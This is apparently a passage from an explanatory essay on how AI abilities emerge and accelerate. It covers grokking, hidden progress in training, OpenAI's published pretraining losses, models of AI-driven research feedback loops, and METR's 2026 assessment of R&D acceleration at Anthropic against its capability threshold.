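The steps are also not independent in practice. Suppose a model that gets 80% of steps right learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes. Each step now succeeds 90% of the time, and the success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 11% to 35%. By learning one habit, checking its work, the model improves at every long task at once. This is a real change in skill, and it could happen fast. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's increasing use of "wait" may have been such a change, though its base model already reconsidered its answers occasionally.

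### Grokking

Some jumps remain even when researchers use a gentler scoring rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the best-known example in *Grokking*. They trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of the table for division on a clock with 97 hours and tested it on the other half.

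The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps but did badly on the hidden ones. It showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get the hidden entries right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking. Someone who had stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

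*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network. The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind used in language models. It learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, which means that totals wrap around to 0 at 113, as the hours do on a clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them.

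The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, using sines and cosines. It combines the angles for a and b with standard trigonometric identities, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. It then compares that angle with the angle for every possible answer, c:

score for c = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

The number k sets how many times the 113 numbers wrap around the circle, and the network adds up the results for several values of k. A cosine is never larger than 1, and every cosine in the sum equals 1 when c is the right answer. One value of k would not be enough, because with k = 1, an answer that is off by one gets 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. With k = 41, the same wrong answer gets −0.65. Adding the two results makes the right answer stand out clearly from this wrong one.

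Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could go back through the training run and measure when it developed. They deleted everything in the network's output except the wave patterns that the mechanism uses, and checked how well what was left performed. They also deleted only the wave patterns, to see how much the network had come to depend on them.

The network memorised its training examples during roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between then and about pass 9,400, the rotation mechanism gradually formed, but performance on the hidden sums stayed poor. Training then removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the hidden sums, and performance on those sums improved sharply. The memorised answers were removed because training penalised large parameter values, and the rotation mechanism could produce the same answers with smaller ones.

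Here the network's score and its usefulness on new sums both jumped, but the mechanism behind them took thousands of passes to develop. An observer with the right internal measurement could have seen the change coming. The researchers found that measurement only after analyzing the finished network, so it would not have helped anyone watching the first run.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

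*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that the loss can stay flat while a solution forms. The loss can therefore hide gradual learning, as a pass-or-fail test can, even though it gives partial credit for every prediction.

Researchers trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. For example, imagine 50 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of three particular switches are on. The network receives random settings of all 50 switches and has to predict whether the lamp is lit. It is not given which three switches matter, and there are 19,600 possible trios.

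Even if you know two of the three switches, you will be right only half the time, because the third is on half the time and reverses the answer whenever it is on. The network's predictions don't improve until it uses all three switches, so no scoring rule for them can measure progress before then. The loss stays at the level of guessing for a long time and then drops abruptly.

Barak and colleagues found that the network gradually learns which three switches are relevant, although it looks as if it tries trios at random until it finds the right one. Each training step tends to push the parameters connected to those switches slightly differently from the others. These pushes add up, and once their total is large enough, the predictions improve rapidly. The researchers could see the progress even while the loss was flat by tracking how far the parameters had moved.

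Sparse parity is an extreme case, since most real tasks reward partial knowledge somewhat. But a program with two faults may fail its test until someone fixes both, and a proof fails if it lacks one necessary idea. Skills that require several pieces at once could develop in a similar way.

### Do large models show the same transitions?

In the grokking experiments, networks went through a small set of examples thousands of times. A language model is trained on much of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later. It is therefore risky to use the timing of generalisation in these small networks to predict when large ones will generalise.

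Larger models undergo at least one fairly sudden internal change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes it in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An induction head is a component that looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Abernathy" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head makes "Abernathy" a more likely prediction. These components formed during a short period early in training, and at the same time the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. The change also left a small bump in the loss curve. In small models, the researchers altered the induction heads and showed that these components caused much of the improvement. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

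More recent work looks for transitions that leave no visible bump. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved during a single pass through its training data. They report that the model went from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data. OLMoE sends each token through a selection of smaller networks, and the routes that different texts took through them became more alike as the model generalised.

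In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra make a related case from experiments on smaller models. They split the loss into separate curves for groups of similar examples. The loss on some groups fell abruptly while the overall curve was smooth.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when it learns each skill suddenly. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each in a single night, spread evenly over 100 nights, and each skill lowers the average loss by 0.0005. The loss then falls by 0.005 every night, but a test that depends on one of those skills goes from complete failure to complete success overnight. A developer who watches only the average loss would see nothing unusual.

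*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) links sudden abilities more directly to the average loss. The researchers trained models of different sizes and found that models with the same pretraining loss got about the same test results. On some tests, including exam questions and arithmetic word problems, every model stayed near the level of guessing until its loss fell below about 2.2, and then began to improve. This also happened with smoother scoring rules, which is a reason to doubt that scoring explains every jump.

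The public evidence on internal transitions comes from models far smaller and weaker than frontier models. Outsiders can't inspect a frontier model's checkpoints, so they mostly have to rely on what its developer publishes.

### OpenAI's loss measurements

OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, released loss figures for its base models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI measures this loss on text that it keeps out of training. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the text is a fixed snapshot of the company's internal code.

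Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities, another name for cross-entropy losses. The table converts them to perplexities and to the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right token.

| What Pachocki links to the value | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
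| Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| A run of groundbreaking mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Further abilities, not yet known | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that after the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about arrived one after another in a single Slack thread.

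He also says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is partly why he proposes that developers agree on shared limits tied to the measure. The loss may be fairly easy to extrapolate, but it is harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

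The differences in the table look small because they are averages per token, but they compound over longer texts. Over a passage of 100 tokens, going from 0.91 to 0.76 per token lowers the total loss by 15, which makes that exact passage about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as probable. This doesn't make the model 3.3 million times better at programming, since many different programs can do the same job.

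The average loss also doesn't show which tokens improved. Suppose it falls by 0.05, a total of 5 over 100 tokens. Every token might have become about 5% more probable, which a user would hardly notice. Or 99 tokens might be unchanged while the probability of the remaining one rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, for example from 0.5% to 74%. If that token begins the decisive step in a proof, the model has gone from almost never finding the idea to usually finding it.

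Gradual improvement in the model could explain Pachocki's experience. Suppose there are 200 open problems that each need 50 correct steps in a row, and a model makes ten attempts at each. If it gets 85% of steps right, we should expect it to solve fewer than one of the 200 problems. At 92%, we should expect about 29. This would seem sudden to the people reading the solutions, even though the model's accuracy per step had risen by only seven percentage points. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would spread the solutions out more, but the model could still quickly solve a large batch of problems that had been just out of reach.

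The loss has also been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, describes a line fitted to OpenAI's data that falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. If new abilities arrive at particular values of the loss, developers now have much less time between one new ability and the next.

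### How much the loss can explain

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Over those years, though, OpenAI's models went from struggling with competition mathematics to doing it very well. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and other training after the base model was finished.

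Pachocki accepts that the measure misses this kind of progress. He notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do but doesn't change its perplexity. Mowshowitz also lists similar losses for GPT-4.5, from 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026. GPT-4.5 didn't have the reasoning training that later models received, so two base models that predict code about equally well can become products with very different abilities.

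A low enough loss may make an ability possible, but users may not see it until someone finds the right training method, possibly years later. GPT-4 could already reason in steps to some extent, which according to Pachocki prompted OpenAI to develop the ability further. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) similarly describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. A sudden new ability can therefore come from a better base model or from a better way of using an old one, and designers can detect only the first from the loss.

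Part of the curve's shape could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, but Mowshowitz himself doubts that the shape is an artefact. If the loss on single tokens varies by about 2 around the average, then with 10,000 tokens the average would be uncertain by about 0.02, as much as the loss used to fall in a year. With a million tokens, the uncertainty would be only 0.002. Testing every model on the same text cancels some of this error, because a passage that is hard for one model is usually hard for the next. Noise could explain some of the small steps between neighbouring models, but probably not a fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

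The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have a larger effect. OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published values may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a 3,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokeniser cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900 longer ones, the first model's loss per token is 0.90 and the second's is 1.00, so the second looks worse even though it predicts the file just as well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a comparison of 19 models on another set of text, found that differences in tokenisation could affect perplexity by up to 21.6%. That would change log-perplexity by about 0.20, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model. A tokeniser change between one company's models probably has a much smaller effect on results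 for code.

If the newer tokeniser does produce longer tokens, it would have made the later models look worse than they were, and might have hidden steady progress during part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. It wouldn't explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

In one comparison, Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenisers, he suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which gives both models in the example above the same result.

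The choice of text also matters. A developer can lower the loss on code by adding more code to the pretraining data, without making the model better at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that code would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Google DeepMind researchers also point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a model can predict text well and still be wrong.

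Even an accurate curve wouldn't show that a lower loss caused the mathematical results. Mowshowitz notes that everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will appear correlated. A newer model may also have had better reasoning training or more time to work on each problem. OpenAI could test whether the lower loss was responsible by giving an older and a newer base model the same later training and the same open problems. Raschka wants the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show whether the faster fall came from better methods or just from larger training runs.

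The importance of the 0.68 to 0.70 range also depends on how low the loss can go. Some of the code, such as an arbitrary name a programmer chose, is impossible to predict, so the loss can never reach zero. If the lowest possible value is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the error a model could still eliminate. If the lowest value is 0.30, the same step would remove only 15%. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know the lowest possible value, and he expects smaller and smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it.

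## What happens when a trained system helps build its successor

The learning described so far happens while a developer trains a model. A second loop begins when the developer uses the finished model to help build its successor. The model writes code for the next training run, designs and runs experiments, and builds environments for the next model to practise in. If the next model is better at this work, the one after it can arrive sooner or improve more.

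Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at fixing software. An engineer asks the current model to write 500 faulty programs as practice material, run small training experiments with different mixtures of them, and chart the results. The engineer then picks the mixture for the next big training run. The model has done most of the work, but a person decided what to investigate and judged the results.

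In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic divides its history into stages of this kind. From 2023 to 2025, staff copied short pieces of code out of chatbots. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and today's agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the last stage, in which models build and train their successors.

This loop is much slower than reinforcement learning, where the model improves after every batch of attempts. A company has to train, test and start using a new model before its research gets any faster. Researchers may also need an expensive training run to find out whether an idea about training works, while a verifier can check in seconds whether a program runs.

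### When the loop accelerates

Better models speed up research, but research gets harder as people use up the easy improvements. The returns parameter, r, measures the balance between the two. It is the number of times the level of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The level of software is how much ability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power.

The level of software, S, grows in proportion to Eʳ, where E is all the research effort spent so far. To double S, the developer has to multiply E by 2^(1/r). If r is 1 and it took 100 researcher-years to reach today's level, the next doubling takes another 100, the one after that 200, and the next 400. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

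Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that research labour doubles whenever software does, because the same chips can then run twice as many equally good AI researchers. The work grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) and the workforce by a factor of 2, so the time per doubling changes by this factor:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the factor is 1 and growth continues at a steady rate. At r = 1.2, it is 0.89, so every doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.7, it is 1.35, so every doubling takes 35% longer. The table compares these cases if the first doubling takes six months.

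| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 87 months | 26.7 years |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last with AI labour, but would take 2.7 times as long with a fixed number of researchers. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without making progress accelerate.

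The formula stops being credible if we follow it too far. At r = 1.2, it implies that the first ten doublings take about 38 months and that infinitely many more happen in the following 17. Software can't improve without limit on a fixed set of chips, and r will presumably fall as good ideas run out. Training time also limits the pace. If doublings take two months but a company needs three months to train a model, it can't put each doubling to work before the next one. The formula is more useful for asking whether the first few doublings will get shorter or longer.

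### The case that r is above 1

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to estimate this balance in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They began with a one-off gain. Soon after AI systems can do the whole job of an AI researcher, a company could run many times more of them than there are leading human researchers, so progress would be much faster than today. They then asked whether progress would keep accelerating without new chips.

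To answer this, they compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software doubles every six months and effort doubles every nine, r is 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5. If effort instead doubles every five months, r is 0.83.

Forethought settled on an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. The research group Epoch had estimated eight months for training efficiency, which leaves out improvements made after pretraining. An informal estimate had the cost of running a model halving every 3.6 months, but that included the effects of cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins. Rates in other fields vary widely. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and, by a rougher estimate, every 25 days in the video game Dota. In a study of algorithms in general, nearly half of the types hardly improved over several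 decades.

Forethought used the number of human researchers to represent effort and concluded that software has probably been improving faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs, and Epoch's 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 5 to 14 months. If research effort hypothetically doubled every seven months, r would be 1.4 at the short end of that interval, implying acceleration, and 0.5 at the long end, implying a marked slowdown. On the other hand, the efficiency figures may be too low, because they miss most of the progress that consists of models doing new things.

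### Would the loop run out of data?

A successor needs training data as well as researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) examines several ways that data could run short and concludes that shortages would slow the loop but not stop it from accelerating.

The amount of data is the least worrying of these, because better software needs less data and computing power to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

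Improving the quality of training data is harder. Developers currently do it by drawing on human skill. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI systems are better than the best people, they will have no one to copy and will have to construct better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Reinforcement learning can already produce training material above the human level, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

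A model could match human researchers at today's methods and then fall behind them at using new methods it invents. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind them, because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. If a model invented a replacement, no such literature would exist. A few papers written by the model wouldn't be enough, because current models need far more examples than people do.

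Forethought treats each of these as a constant handicap. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first three doublings would have taken 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months. If every doubling takes 50% longer, they take 9, 8 and 7.1 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

The acceleration depends on the handicap staying constant. If the handicap grew by 15% with each doubling, because each new method was further from anything people had written about, the factor of 0.89 would become 1.02 and the acceleration would disappear. A growing handicap seems possible, at least until models learn from as few examples as people do.

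Forethought also answers the objection that models would need millions of recorded examples of every job before they could automate the economy. It argues that learning algorithms transfer well between fields, even though trained models don't. AlphaZero's Go network couldn't play chess, but the same algorithm mastered both games. If models working inside a data centre discovered an algorithm that learns from few examples, it would probably work on jobs outside the data centre too. The argument is plausible, but Go and chess can be simulated and scored perfectly, and most jobs can't be.

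Data shortages could also delay the start of the loop. Models have plenty of code to learn from but far fewer records of good judgement about which research to pursue. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer to other tasks as little as they often have, developers may need to build environments for most parts of AI research before models can take it over.

### Experiments and tasks that resist automation

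AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week, then 100 times as many researchers will choose those experiments more carefully but still run only 100. But Forethought argued in 2025 that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips might later run 200 or 400.

That works for small experiments, but some improvements show their value only in very large training runs. Forethought's 2026 analysis notes that past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and that it might have been half as fast without that growth. In that case, the true value of r would be half the estimate. An estimate of 1.2 would become 0.6, and each doubling would take 59% longer than the last instead of 11% less time. Forethought accepts that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion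 driven by software alone.

The formula also holds only if AI does all the work. Suppose people still have to choose research directions and approve expensive runs, so that total research labour grows by only 50% when software doubles. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last (1.78 ÷ 1.5). Steady growth would require an r of about 1.7.

For the same reason, a large speed-up in coding is weak evidence of a large speed-up in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal estimate from 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. Overall progress would speed up by less than that unless the rest of research sped up too.

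Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, arrived at a higher figure, estimating that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It is hard to believe that they completed eight times as many projects. Researchers have probably turned to projects that need more code, because code has become easier to produce. Kwa tried several economic models that allow for this, and all of them implied that output had more than doubled. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

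In July 2026, METR published a discussion by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of how strong this feedback would need to be to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. Such a loop can still speed up research a lot. For example, AI help might make a company's research 1.7 times as fast, while the company still depends on more chips and staff to keep up that pace.

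### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since looked for this loop inside Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

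Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much code its teams wrote and how much they spent on AI agents, and internal surveys. The team also held about 15 interviews. These excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Members of the team disagreed about how to read the evidence, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, though most came to accept the estimate.

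The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores rose as much in that year as in the two years before it.

More computing power would be the simplest explanation, but METR checked Anthropic's figures for several kinds of training and is confident that compute growth had not sped up in a way that would explain the result. Anthropic was certainly using more compute, but steady growth in compute produces steady growth in scores. Suppose a company doubles its training compute every six months and each doubling adds 3 points to the index. Compute then adds 6 points a year, and to add 12 the company would have to start doubling every three months. METR's finding covers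 training compute, so it doesn't rule out that Anthropic's researchers benefited from having more chips for experiments or for running the agents that help them.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

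Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a full account could serve as a roadmap for competitors. If the evidence would speed up other companies, that is a sound reason to withhold it. McCandlish acknowledged that withholding it is also commercially convenient.

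### How to estimate a break in a trend

To see where a figure like 1.9 comes from, and why it can move so much, consider a company with these invented scores:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | October 2024 | 100 |
| B | April 2025 | 105 |
| C | October 2025 | 110 |
| D | April 2026 | 118 |
| E (unreleased) | October 2026 | 130 |

The company gained 10 points a year up to October 2025. After that, someone who can see only the released models finds a gain of 8 points in six months, or 16 a year, which is 1.6 times the old rate. With the unreleased model E included, the gain is 20 points in a year, or twice the old rate.

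The extra model also makes the estimate more certain. Suppose any score could be wrong by up to 2 points in either direction, and treat the old rate as known. The gain from C to D could then be from 4 to 12 points, or 0.8 to 2.4 times the old rate, so an outsider couldn't be sure the rate had changed. The gain from C to E would be between 16 and 24 points, or 1.6 to 2.4 times the old rate.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose other companies were gaining 14 points a year before October 2025, and a researcher decides that 10 was unusually low and uses 14 instead. The same gain of 20 points is then an acceleration of only 1.4, rather than 2.

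Both effects appear in the real estimates. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model and its tests, gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. METR's alternative analyses produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range reflects choices about method, while the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects noise in the data under one set of choices.

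In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5. This is compatible with METR's result, whose interval starts at 1.5 and which draws on later models. Still, it shows that the evidence for a doubling is new and that much of it comes from models outsiders can't test.

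A one-off jump in scores can also look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose the same company had introduced a larger type of model in April 2026 that added 10 points at once, and progress had otherwise continued at 10 points a year. C, D and E would have scored 110, 125 and 130, and a straight line from C to E would still give 20 points a year.

Something like this may have happened with Mythos, a larger type of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. On this reading, the rate did increase, but by less than METR's headline figure. dprkay also suspected that some of the unreleased models were versions of the same base models as released ones, in which case the chart contains fewer independent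 pieces of evidence than points.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called the figure very uncertain. The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research. If the pace of progress doubled, 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale would be a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

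Anthropic's staff told METR that research was speeding up mainly because people worked with AI, and that AI working fully autonomously had contributed less, although there were signs that it would soon play a larger role.

Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and were estimating their own productivity, not the company's. The figure of 12 could still be consistent with the work as a whole going about twice as fast, if 55% of it became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same.

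Progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025, when its agents were much weaker than they are now, which makes it less likely that AI caused the acceleration. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role at that point. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR argues that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for so long.

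The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that reinforcement learning, rather than coding agents, may explain why Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later.

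This objection is serious because OpenAI's faster rate also lasted, so a speed-up that persists for a year is not enough to show that AI is causing it. The objection would be weaker if Anthropic's rate rose again with no new training method to explain it. METR may have seen better evidence on this point, but the public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki similarly attributes his company's acceleration mainly to its investment in research and computing power. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could have sped up at around the same time for different reasons, or METR may be overestimating how much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

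Direct tests of AI systems as researchers have had less impressive results than the company-wide figures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic now has more capable models. Still, the result fits what Anthropic staff told METR, that the models are strong at carrying out research and people still contribute a lot of the judgement.

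### Whether it will continue

METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is some evidence against the compute objection, but only over a short period and in a company that keeps adding chips. It doesn't show that r is above 1, since the formula holds the number of chips fixed.

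The estimate of a doubling could also be wrong in either direction. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, where reinforcement learning helps most, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But if AI takes over more research tasks, progress could speed up beyond the current rate.

Lifland and colleagues have shortened their forecasts considerably because of METR's report. They all now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. Previously, even the team member who expected the fastest progress gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their reasoning depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. If reinforcement learning explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, as nostalgebraist suggests, AI is contributing much less and there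 is less reason to expect the loop to strengthen quickly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had extrapolated. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released similarly detailed figures. So his evidence doesn't refute METR's estimate, but it is a reason to doubt that twice the progress on an index means twice the progress on research.

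### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic has set a capability threshold at twofold acceleration, when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

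METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic intends as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

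Whether she is right depends partly on whether the threshold counts all acceleration since the baseline period or only the part that AI caused. METR's central estimate of two is enough for the first, but the central estimate for AI's part is about 1.7, which falls short. At the top of METR's range, where progress is three times as fast, an 80% share would give 2.4. Anthropic's models were already helping its researchers before October 2025, so a comparison with that period may underestimate how much AI speeds up research.

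A threshold like this is hard to enforce when the measurement is so uncertain. If estimates can easily be off by 0.4, a developer that waits for clear proof of a doubling might not act until the true figure is well above two. The developer also chooses the index and the baseline, and holds most of the data.

Anthropic's earlier evidence was even weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that by August, Anthropic's best tests of individual research tasks had become too easy for its models. Once the models pass all these tests, the company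 has to judge where it stands from broader signs such as the index. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its position.

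## How well designers have predicted what training will produce

METR and Anthropic measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving only after those models existed. A forecast made before a training run would give a developer more time to prepare.

Developers can predict a model's loss quite accurately as long as they keep training in the same way. They predict scores on particular tests less accurately, especially on tests that current models fail completely. Nobody has a dependable method for predicting abilities that no one has thought to test.

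### How a scaling-law forecast works

Larger training runs lower the loss in a regular way, and researchers call a formula for this pattern a scaling law. To make a forecast, a developer trains several small models by the same method, fits a curve to their losses and extends it to the size of the planned run. The usual curve is a power law with a floor:

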